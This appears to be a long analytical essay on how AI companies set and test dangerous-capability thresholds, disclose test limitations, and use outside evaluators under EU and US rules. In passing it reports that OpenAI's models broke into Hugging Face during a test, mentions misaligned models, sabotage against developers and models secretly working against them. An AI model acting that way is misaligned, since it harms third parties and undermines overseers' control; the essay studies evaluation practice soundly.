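Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index want Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. They also ask OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. METR notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk too.

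The best argument for numbers is that publishing one beforehand makes it much harder for a company with a commercial interest in the result to choose the dangerous score after seeing its model's score. A number would also have narrowed the argument over the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had said in 2025 that "many" meant four of ten listed types of system, Johnson and the company could at least have argued about the same facts.

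In October 2024, Anthropic stopped using evaluations specified in advance. It said that such tests can miss new risks or give a warning well before a model is dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that getting board approval for each one beforehand was impractical. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, similarly prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of these risks is still developing.

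Models have saturated tests quickly, which supports this. A company that had defined danger in 2024 as a certain score on capture-the-flag challenges would now have to call many ordinary models dangerous or change its definition. A number can also look more scientific than it is. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale between a model that passed its checks and a dangerous one. The company later dropped the figure because nobody could predict how much margin was needed.

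But the fixed rules in that first policy also made violations easier to identify. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, had left basic elicitation methods out of some tests, and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. It thought these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible. It could identify them only because the policy set specific requirements. It is much harder to tell whether a company has broken a promise to make a strong argument for safety.

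Some thresholds already contain numbers. For AI research, OpenAI's "Critical" level includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, whereas Anthropic looks for a twofold acceleration. If AI made a company's research three times as fast, the company could be past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's. Comparing the numbers reveals this disagreement but doesn't establish which threshold is right.

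Insisting on measurement can also narrow what a company looks for. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that the framework covers only specific dangers that OpenAI can name and measure. For example, OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of its main categories in 2025, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information, but that limit on testing doesn't make the danger any smaller.

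Most of the companies' objections apply to a score that alone determines whether a model is judged dangerous. They are much weaker against a score at which the company must investigate further, which is the purpose of OpenAI's indicative thresholds and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. A company could publish such scores before each round of testing and replace them when they become outdated. If it then decided that a model above the score was safe, it would have to explain why. Reed and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2025, and the objections that scores become outdated or imply false precision don't seem to be good reasons to refuse.

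OpenAI has since suggested a more general measure. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company wants leading developers to prove that they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. It regards perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the closest thing to an IQ score for models, and would combine it with other tests. Perplexity doesn't depend on a set of questions that models can exhaust. But it doesn't directly measure any particular danger, since a model could become better at predicting text without becoming much better at, say, virology. OpenAI accepts that such a score doesn't show whether people can control a model.

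### Thresholds that change

Anthropic's original policy required stricter safeguards once a model reached certain thresholds of ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls these requirements "if-then" commitments. The third version, in force since February 24, 2026, keeps the thresholds, but for each one Anthropic now lists its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone.

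Crossing the CB-2 threshold changes what Anthropic thinks developers ought to do more than it changes what Anthropic has promised to do itself. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the threat. For the industry, it recommends the much more demanding step of making a strong argument that even well-resourced groups would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

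Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the least careful companies could set the pace. It also says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The risk of pausing alone is a reason not to promise a pause, but it doesn't justify a vague threshold, because a company can say precisely what it would count as dangerous without committing in advance to a response.

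Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, and three of those revisions changed the definition of a threshold. In May, it rewrote the CB-2 threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, and that Anthropic regards the change as a clarification. The new wording is more concrete, but the threshold may be harder to meet. A model that halved the time such a team needed, without replacing any specialist, could arguably have met the old threshold but would probably not meet the new one.

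The other two revisions concerned AI research. In April, Anthropic clarified that the threshold meant a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. In July, it decided that the threshold would not be met if AI only kept progress steady by making up for a slowdown from other causes, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. This reasoning is coherent, and Anthropic published it along with the change, while admitting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it needs to show that it didn't choose the new definition to suit them. It could do so by publishing the verdict on its latest model under both the old wording and the new.

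OpenAI is changing its framework after its first "Critical" model, although in 2025 it had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was under way, and two weeks later OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 criteria. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says the company now reviews safety before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. These reviews give OpenAI more chances to stop, but the reviewers will still need to know what result should make them do so.

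## What companies say their tests cannot show

The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold need to know how far they can trust the tests. Companies now write a good deal about this in their system cards and risk reports. A company that admits a weakness in a test can change its verdict on the model, the safeguards it applies, or the test it uses next time. If it changes none of these, it should be able to explain why.

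The admissions differ in what they should do to the conclusion:

- Known direction: the company says a score is probably too low or too high.
- Thin evidence: there were few experts or few runs, so the truth could be well above or below the result.
- Doubtful test: the task may not represent the threat, so the score may reveal little about the danger.
- General disclaimer: the company says that testing is imperfect, without saying which result this affects or by how much.

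### Errors with a known direction

A company that knows whether an error raises or lowers a test score can often correct for it. OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra scored too high on ExploitBench because it remembered flaws used in the test, so it retested the model on newer ones.

In the September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes an error that probably had the opposite effect, making the model seem less capable than it is. The company decided that the model fell short of CB-2, its threshold for replacing the scarce specialists who could develop new chemical or biological weapons. It relied heavily on weaknesses that experts noticed while working with the model, such as a lack of original ideas and overly optimistic plans. But the experts generally used an earlier, helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than the final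 model's.

Anthropic did not change its conclusion. It said that similar weaknesses were easy to see in the final model, that the problem reduced its confidence "modestly", and that it was working on a fix for future tests. This is reasonable if the two versions are nearly alike, but the card doesn't include separate expert ratings for them, so readers can't compare the two.

Outside reviewers found another possible underestimate of a model's abilities. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with the verdict but questions a test in which the model predicts how RNA sequences will perform and designs better ones. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the test, while the model got two hours and a million tokens (the word fragments that models process). The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated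 that the people had two to ten times the model's resources.

Anthropic's results give some support to this concern. When Anthropic gave the model 24 hours, twice as many tokens and eight reports from an earlier model's attempts, the scores rose on every measure. But the reports may account for the whole improvement, so Anthropic would have to vary only the time and tokens to find out whether they helped.

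### Thin evidence

Thin evidence should make a company less sure of its verdict, even if the wording stays the same. Suppose a company's confidence that a model is below a threshold falls from 95 to 80 percent. It will still call the model "below the threshold", but by its own estimate the chance that it is wrong has risen from 5 to 20 percent.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It made the change because it had become less certain, and cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved during cyber tests.

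Anthropic kept its risk rating for automated AI research at "low", but with less confidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had become saturated and it saw early signs that research might be speeding up. "Low" covers a wide range of risk, and Anthropic hasn't said how much more confidence it would have to lose before changing the rating.

A company can also change its safeguards without changing its verdict. Anthropic holds its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and it restricts this model's help with biology research more than that of weaker models. Anthropic says the extra restrictions are there because of the model's advanced abilities in biology. They also offer some protection if the verdict is wrong.

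The evidence on chemistry is especially thin because only three experts rated the model's help. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0 out of 4, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple web searches. A fourth expert could have made the panel look nearly unanimous or evenly split. The outside reviewers think fewer than ten experts may have taken part across biology and chemistry, and they want Anthropic to recruit more. Anthropic published the individual ratings but did not mention the panel's size when it explained its remaining doubts.

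### Tests that may not represent the threat

Anthropic is dropping one biology test because it no longer trusts what the test measures. In the test, built by SecureBio, a model designs DNA fragments that should assemble into a dangerous virus and get past the checks that DNA suppliers run. Mythos 5.1 met all five grading criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic's threshold for even "low concern" was success on all ten, but it still warned that the scores might not be "meaningful proxies" for whether the DNA would work. The automatic grading can reject workable designs and accept useless ones. Anthropic had given similar warnings in earlier cards and kept using the test.

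Anthropic also discounted an alarming result. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns well enough to score in the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. The use of simulated people would be just as much a reason to discount a low score, so a company that discounts high scores on such a test can't later cite low ones as evidence of safety.

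Google DeepMind replaced a cyber test before its models had solved every challenge in it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the company's alert threshold. Google DeepMind had expected this and had commissioned a harder set that simulates whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 new challenges, and the company concluded that the model was still below the level it counts as dangerous. The new set is an improvement because it is more realistic. But the company called these results preliminary and did not report how far the model got in each attack, which matters because a model that completes most of an attack could still save a skilled person a great deal of work.

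A company may call one type of test insufficient for one model but use only that type for another. Anthropic says that automated biology tests are "necessary but not sufficient" for judging models as capable as Mythos, so it also consults experts. In October 2026, it said it had used only automated tests for chemical and biological risk in Claude Haiku 5.5, its new small model, because the model was not among its most capable (Anthropic, 2026). It inferred that Haiku 5.5 was below CB-2 because stronger models were also below it.

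This inference is probably right, but it depends on the smaller model being weaker at the skills that matter. Haiku 5.5 outperformed both Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on one part of the RNA test, predicting the properties of sequences. Anthropic disclosed this exception but discounted it because Haiku 5.5 had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences.

### General disclaimers

When OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below "Critical", it added a general warning about the limits of benchmarks. The warning would have been equally true of any model with any score, and it gave readers no way to judge how much less they should trust this rating, although it looks prescient because the attack on Hugging Face began two days later.

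A general doubt can still affect a decision if the company's rules make allowance for it. Google DeepMind says its verdicts include a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a dangerous level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. It did this with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, because at first it couldn't rule out dangerous ability in biology and related fields. It doesn't say how large the margin is, so outsiders can't tell whether greater doubt would lead to a larger margin.

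### Google DeepMind's open question

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind acknowledges an "open question" about the "disconnect between model evaluations and real-world risk" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It says tests are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially where the work depends on tacit knowledge. This is among the frankest statements any company has made about its tests, because it casts doubt on inferring real-world danger from any written test.

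Google DeepMind responded by citing early results from Panoplia Laboratories' laboratory trial of novices. This was appropriate, since a laboratory trial measures some of what written tests leave out. But the report on Gemini 3 Pro gives no figures from the trial, and Google DeepMind listed the trial among several sources that "do not show evidence" of dangerous help. That wording is accurate, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit.

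In an earlier edition of its framework, Google DeepMind said it was "not clear" how far its capability levels would translate into real harm, and that it had chosen conservative levels. In September 2025, it revised the framework to focus more directly on expected harm and less on ability alone. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had set off the alert for these weapons under the old rules, but Gemini 3 Pro did not under the new ones, although it scored notably higher than Deep Think on questions about assembling DNA and about the same on virology troubleshooting.

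The new approach may be more accurate, since ability alone doesn't cause harm. But Google DeepMind calls its estimates of expected harm "highly uncertain", so it has replaced a cautious rule with a calculation that may be no more reliable. The change had little practical effect for Gemini 3 Pro, because the company kept its safeguards as a precaution. In July 2026, *Frontier Safety*, the company's web page for safety reports, still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report, so it offered no later account of how the company is dealing with its open question.

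### The caveat that disappeared

AI Lab Watch noticed that when Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company called its version of LAB-Bench saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. Anthropic dropped this warning from the Claude 4 card, which still gave the test its own section but said only that the new models were below the threshold.

The omission hardly mattered for Claude Opus 4, which got stronger safeguards anyway, but it mattered more for Claude Sonnet 4, because Anthropic said it had established that Sonnet 4 didn't need them. Someone who read only the Claude 4 card would have counted the LAB-Bench result as evidence for that claim.

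The two statements are also hard to reconcile. If Sonnet 3.7 had already saturated the test, its successors should have scored about as high. Scores may have levelled off below the threshold, perhaps because the answer key contained errors. If so, even a very capable model would stay below the threshold, and its score would not be reassuring. Anthropic may also have changed the test or the threshold, or included the result only for comparison. It doesn't explain the discrepancy, though one sentence would have been enough.

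Anthropic had other evidence about Sonnet 4, so its verdict may have been right even without LAB-Bench. The company used the test again in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, but by September 2026 it no longer listed LAB-Bench among the biological-risk tests for Mythos 5.1.

### Can a test show that a model is incapable?

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper bound. In their view, a model's failure on a test proves little because testers have no principled way to know when they have tried everything. A model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might also learn what it lacks from material a user puts into the conversation.

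Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a partial exception for misuse. Let e be the greatest ability that testers bring out of a model, a the greatest that an attacker could bring out, and t the level at which the model becomes dangerous. A company can call the model safe from misuse if

a ≤ e < t

A company only needs to know that its testers are at least as good as attackers at drawing out the model's capabilities, not what the model's absolute limit is. The testers can be if they have helpful-only models and fine-tuning and the attackers don't. But they lose that advantage if somebody steals the model's weights or the company publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments.

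This reasoning fails for a misaligned AI system that acts on its own, because the system may be able to use abilities that no human tester has discovered. Barnett and Thiergart add that testing a finished model may come too late, since such a system could cause harm during training or while the company uses it internally.

They also doubt that companies can count on early warnings. A company that tests for weaker versions of a dangerous ability assumes that these will appear first and that it will test often enough to notice them. But the weaker and dangerous versions could emerge together, or the dangerous one could emerge between two rounds of tests.

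Later events support much of this. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the harm came before the test could inform any verdict. Elicitation also remains difficult, at least in science, where Anthropic says that getting the most out of its models is still "challenging and error-prone", even for researchers with substantial experience using them.

But Barnett and Thiergart go too far when they say that tests don't provide strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. Nobody can prove an upper limit on a model's abilities, yet a company can have good evidence of one. Anthropic's researchers used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their own work before its release, and they had good reason to want it to do more of their jobs. If it could have replaced them, they would probably have noticed. Their use tested the model much more thoroughly than a fixed set of tasks would have, although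 it covered only the uses they thought of.

Companies have also reduced their need for an upper bound by assuming that a model is dangerous and applying safeguards to match. Anthropic does this for known biological and chemical weapons, so a hidden ability to help with those no longer undermines its argument, provided the safeguards are strong enough to contain it. Anthropic still needs an upper bound for CB-2 and automated AI research, because its verdicts there depend on what its models can't do.

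Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, proposed a remedy that doesn't require a perfect test. Developers would state the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one. An assumption is more useful to a reader than a disclaimer because someone can show that it is false. A disclaimer such as "Our results may understate the model's abilities" could accompany any test result. But if a company wrote, "We assume that attackers can't raise this score by more than ten points, because it stopped rising after 40 attempts," an outsider could refute the assumption by raising the score by 20 points.

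### Is it enough to admit the limits?

Companies might reply that they are being criticised for good scientific practice, since researchers are supposed to state the limits of their work, and that a company criticised whenever it does so may stop. This reply is reasonable, because outsiders know about the weaknesses of Anthropic's DNA test and the doubts about Google DeepMind's proxies from those companies' own disclosures. A company that reports no tests gives critics no stated limitations to point to.

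But an admission alone doesn't tell readers how the company reached its decision. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on the companies' safety documents, says a document can be "candid, detailed, and useful" and still leave outsiders unable to trace the decision. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, says Anthropic concedes versions of several objections but "doesn't alter its conclusions".

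According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant help to people trying to develop new weapons. It says the models are still below CB-2 because the threshold now covers only models that can replace scarce specialists. The commentary describes this as a reasonable main scenario but raises the concern that Anthropic ignores other routes to such a weapon. Anthropic therefore assumes that significant help short of replacing a specialist isn't dangerous enough to count, and it needs to justify that assumption separately.

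Some limitations give a company no reason to change its conclusion, and the company can show this briefly. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic discloses that it updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 59 percent and Mythos 5 scored 56 percent. The update reversed their order, with Opus 5 at 55 percent and Mythos 5 at 59 percent. Anthropic published both sets of scores and said the differences weren't meaningful for its verdict on known weapons. Readers can check this because experts average about 22 percent, and both models score far above that on either version.

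## Outside review and legal duties

Companies often say in their system cards that outside experts tested the model, but this can describe very different work. If the invented company with the biology quiz brought in outside experts, one might run a new test, such as a laboratory exercise. Another might repeat the 200 questions to see whether the model still got 110 right. A third might run no test but ask why the company set its threshold at 70 percent, and only this expert would be checking whether the score supports the verdict.

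### Who does which kind of work

Most outside work consists of new tests. The table gives examples, mainly from the Future of Life Institute's evidence on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

| Evaluator | Type of body | Examples of its work |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government | Simulated attack on a company network (Opus 4.7); cyber tasks and practice networks, with limits of 50 or 100 million tokens (GPT-5.5) |
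| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government | Biology and cyber tests (GPT-5.5) |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biology tests (GPT-5.5) |
| Irregular | Security company | Short cyber challenges and long attack scenarios (GPT-5.5) |
| METR | Nonprofit | Tests of how well models work on their own; reviews of companies' risk reports |

An outsider who wants to test a closed model before release needs the company's permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which METR could test without the companies' involvement because anyone can download the weights.

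Outsiders seldom repeat a company's tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 100,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2 percent of the model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 percent about half the time. The collection covers benchmarks of every kind, and different prompts or settings may explain many of the differences. Still, an outsider might not get the same score as the company.

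One reason for the lack of repetition is the resources it takes. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, it fine-tuned a version to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI says this took so many resources that it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. METR (2025) helped produce 17 recommendations for OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI changed its fine-tuning process in response, and its model card for gpt-oss lists the recommendations it adopted and those it didn't.

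OpenAI calls this a methodology review and distinguishes it from an independent evaluation. It also differs from a review of OpenAI's conclusions, because reviewers can find an experiment sound without agreeing with what the company infers from it. OpenAI decided which kinds of recommendation were in scope, and METR describes that scope as intentionally narrow.

### A verdict that METR accepted and an argument that it didn't

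METR examined the reasoning behind a verdict when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Since most of its autonomy tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

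METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticises the answer options employees were given, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45 percent. Even if all 16 employees had ticked that box, Anthropic couldn't have inferred that the chance was very low.

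Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of them had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had applied strong pressure. But a company that follows up only on worrying answers may bias the survey towards reassuring ones. The survey's wording may also have biased the answers, because in one table Anthropic asked employees about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

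METR also found two gaps in the argument. Anthropic had ruled out full automation of research, but AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other sciences, without arguing that AI would become dangerous there before it did in the other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted evidence for it, such as a comparison of models with human experts in several fields.

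METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's verdict, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the risk report. An outsider who checked only whether the verdict was right would have missed this weakness in the report.

METR wrote two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The expected changes were to disclose that one employee hadn't directly answered the question and to describe the software improvements as "modest", the word used in the survey. Those changes would make the account of the survey accurate, but the survey would still be weak evidence, and METR found the argument inadequate in both versions. In its September card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic considered acceleration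 as well as full automation, which addresses one of the gaps, though it may have made that change for reasons other than METR's review.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage, in which a model works against its developer. After the first review, in 2025, Anthropic said that it largely agreed with its reviewers but didn't endorse every concern, and that more time might have settled some disagreements. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the report on Opus 4.6, so it could judge passages that the public can't see.

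### Payment and permission to publish

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its assessments. It relies mainly on donations, which it won't take from employees of frontier AI companies. Its funders include the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small income from advising the European Union's AI Office. But companies give it a significant number of free tokens, which it also uses for its own research, so a company could still make METR's work harder by withdrawing the tokens or refusing access to its next model.

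Companies have also had some control over what METR publishes. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its post on gpt-oss. When METR reviewed the February risk report, Anthropic could remove sensitive information and veto publication. It did neither, and it let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. The review is very critical despite Anthropic's veto power, but a reviewer that depended on the company for income might have been more cautious.

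Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Audit Cards* that evaluators routinely disclose such conditions. They list six things to report: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and whether anybody reviewed their work. The researchers then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by companies and others by outside evaluators, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account.

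The average score was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for selection and payment. All seven reports from outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute) scored 0 for selection and payment. These scores measure only disclosure, so they don't show that any evaluator had a conflict of interest. METR has since published more about its terms. An evaluator could also fill in an audit card perfectly without asking what justified the company's threshold.

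### What the law requires

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring a company to connect its tests to the danger. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations", using methods "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk". Appendix 3.1 of the Code sets three standards for these evaluations:

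- Internal validity: the result reflects what the test is supposed to measure, and not a fault such as a broken tool.
- External validity: the result holds outside the test.
- Reproducibility: somebody else who followed the same method would get the same result.

Appendix 3.2 adds strong elicitation as a standard. A company that reported only a score and a verdict would not show that it had met any of these standards. For a biology quiz, the company would need some evidence that a model with a higher score helps people do more in a laboratory. Google DeepMind called this link an "open question".

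These standards govern how a company tests, and a company can meet them without publishing its reasons. Under another part of the Code, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, in which they justify accepting the model's risks and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are close to the falsification condition that Reed and colleagues looked for in system cards and didn't find. But the report goes to a regulator, so outside readers may still see only the score and the verdict.

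Three American states require publication but ask for less. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to large developers of frontier models. According to the Future of Life Institute, the three laws require a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must include summaries of the developer's "assessments of catastrophic risks from the frontier model", "the results of those assessments" and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

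A company might satisfy these provisions by publishing only a test score and a verdict, since none of the quoted words require it to explain why the result supports the verdict. One could argue that a test score isn't an assessment of catastrophic risk, and that an honest summary of such an assessment would have to mention who might cause the harm and how. The company could probably also meet the duty on outside evaluators by naming them and briefly describing their tests, without disclosing who paid them or whether it could block their findings.

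The laws also refer to assessments that a developer conducts under its own safety framework. A vague framework is therefore hard to enforce, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests.

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These could help a great deal if auditors examine whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions. If auditors had checked only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, its February risk report might have passed, because the company ran a survey, summarised it and reached a conclusion.

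Enforcement is at an early stage. The European Commission sent requests for information in August 2026. A regulator can use such requests to obtain documents that the public never sees, but the requests don't establish whether a company has broken the rules. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. New York's law doesn't take effect until January 2027.

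### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI promised more than any of these laws require. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with the kind of access an employee has, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that includes a voluntary promise to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

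Part of the case for such access is that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which happened much earlier in development. They also can't show whether a company monitors all its internal use of a model, or how it responds when a model does something alarming. Apollo stands to benefit, since it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the dates of the attack support its argument.

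Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. Anthropic is paying for this directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to assessors having other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy.

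The companies and the evaluators then disagreed about who would control publication. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed sources, reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on October 5, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said that it was seeking only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

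Companies have a legitimate concern that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a competitor. But facts about how a company trains its models can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging the risk, so a company allowed to remove secrets from a report can also remove the evidence for a conclusion. Readers are better off if the evaluator may at least disclose where the company made cuts. If Anthropic's right of approval extends to Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator would be a paid business partner whose reports Anthropic could block.

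Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its assessments. SecureBio is also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts in testing frontier models and to hold no equity in the company they assess.

METR's findings in November were the first real test of this arrangement. METR was evidently free to publish an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic's AI-research threshold, but the company's redactions made it harder for readers to check that conclusion. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also request an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so when the August report came out, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*.

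OpenAI moved more slowly. On November 16, it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, for a first phase of embedded assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which may well be true, since the accord is weaker than the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to fuller access.

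Evaluators inside a company also need its staff to speak openly. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, evaluators may learn less from them, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

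An evaluator with excellent access can still work on the wrong question, for instance by running more tests when the company's argument is missing a step. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from the developer's own safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. Apollo is mainly concerned with models that secretly work against their developers, but evaluators could treat claims about biology or hacking in the same way. They would struggle to falsify a claim that a model poses "low" risk, but they could test a more specific claim, such as that beginners with the model succeed at a laboratory task no more often than beginners with only the internet.

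## What a complete argument would contain

A company that calls a model's risk "low" makes a claim about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, but its tests measure only what the model can do. Engineers in other dangerous industries use a risk model, an explicit calculation or diagram, to get from a hazard to the likelihood and size of the harm. They then write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Researchers have started to adapt both tools to AI.

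### From ability to likelihood

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide risk modelling into two parts. An analyst first builds scenarios that set out each step from the source of the danger to the harm, then estimates how likely the steps are and how much damage would follow. A capability score is one input to this calculation. It can't give the risk by itself, because it leaves out who the attackers are, what their targets are and how they would reach them.

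Touzet and colleagues think that published examples, including the Google DeepMind team's study of cyberattacks, are helpful but usually cover only part of the route to harm. They also complain that researchers tend to quantify what is easy to measure instead of what matters in the scenario. The European Union's Code of Practice already calls on companies to model systemic risks, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a process for assessing them, but system cards still rarely include a risk calculation.

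One established method is probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme. Engineers at a nuclear plant use it to work out the probability of each sequence of failures that could damage the reactor core, which shows where an extra safety measure would help most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that the method doesn't transfer easily to AI, because nobody can break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates, as engineers can with the transformers and breakers in a power grid. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never thought of.

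They therefore ask assessors to estimate likelihood and severity only to within broad bands, such as a factor of ten. An assessor who can't tell a 2 percent risk from a 4 percent risk may still be able to tell either from a risk of one in ten thousand. They also ask assessors to write down the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

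### An attack in four steps

An invented example shows what a risk model adds to a test score. Suppose 100 people want to cause an outbreak of disease, and 5 percent of them try each year. Each has to plan the work, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. Their chances of getting through these steps are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The expected number of successes a year is

100 × 0.05 × (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.025

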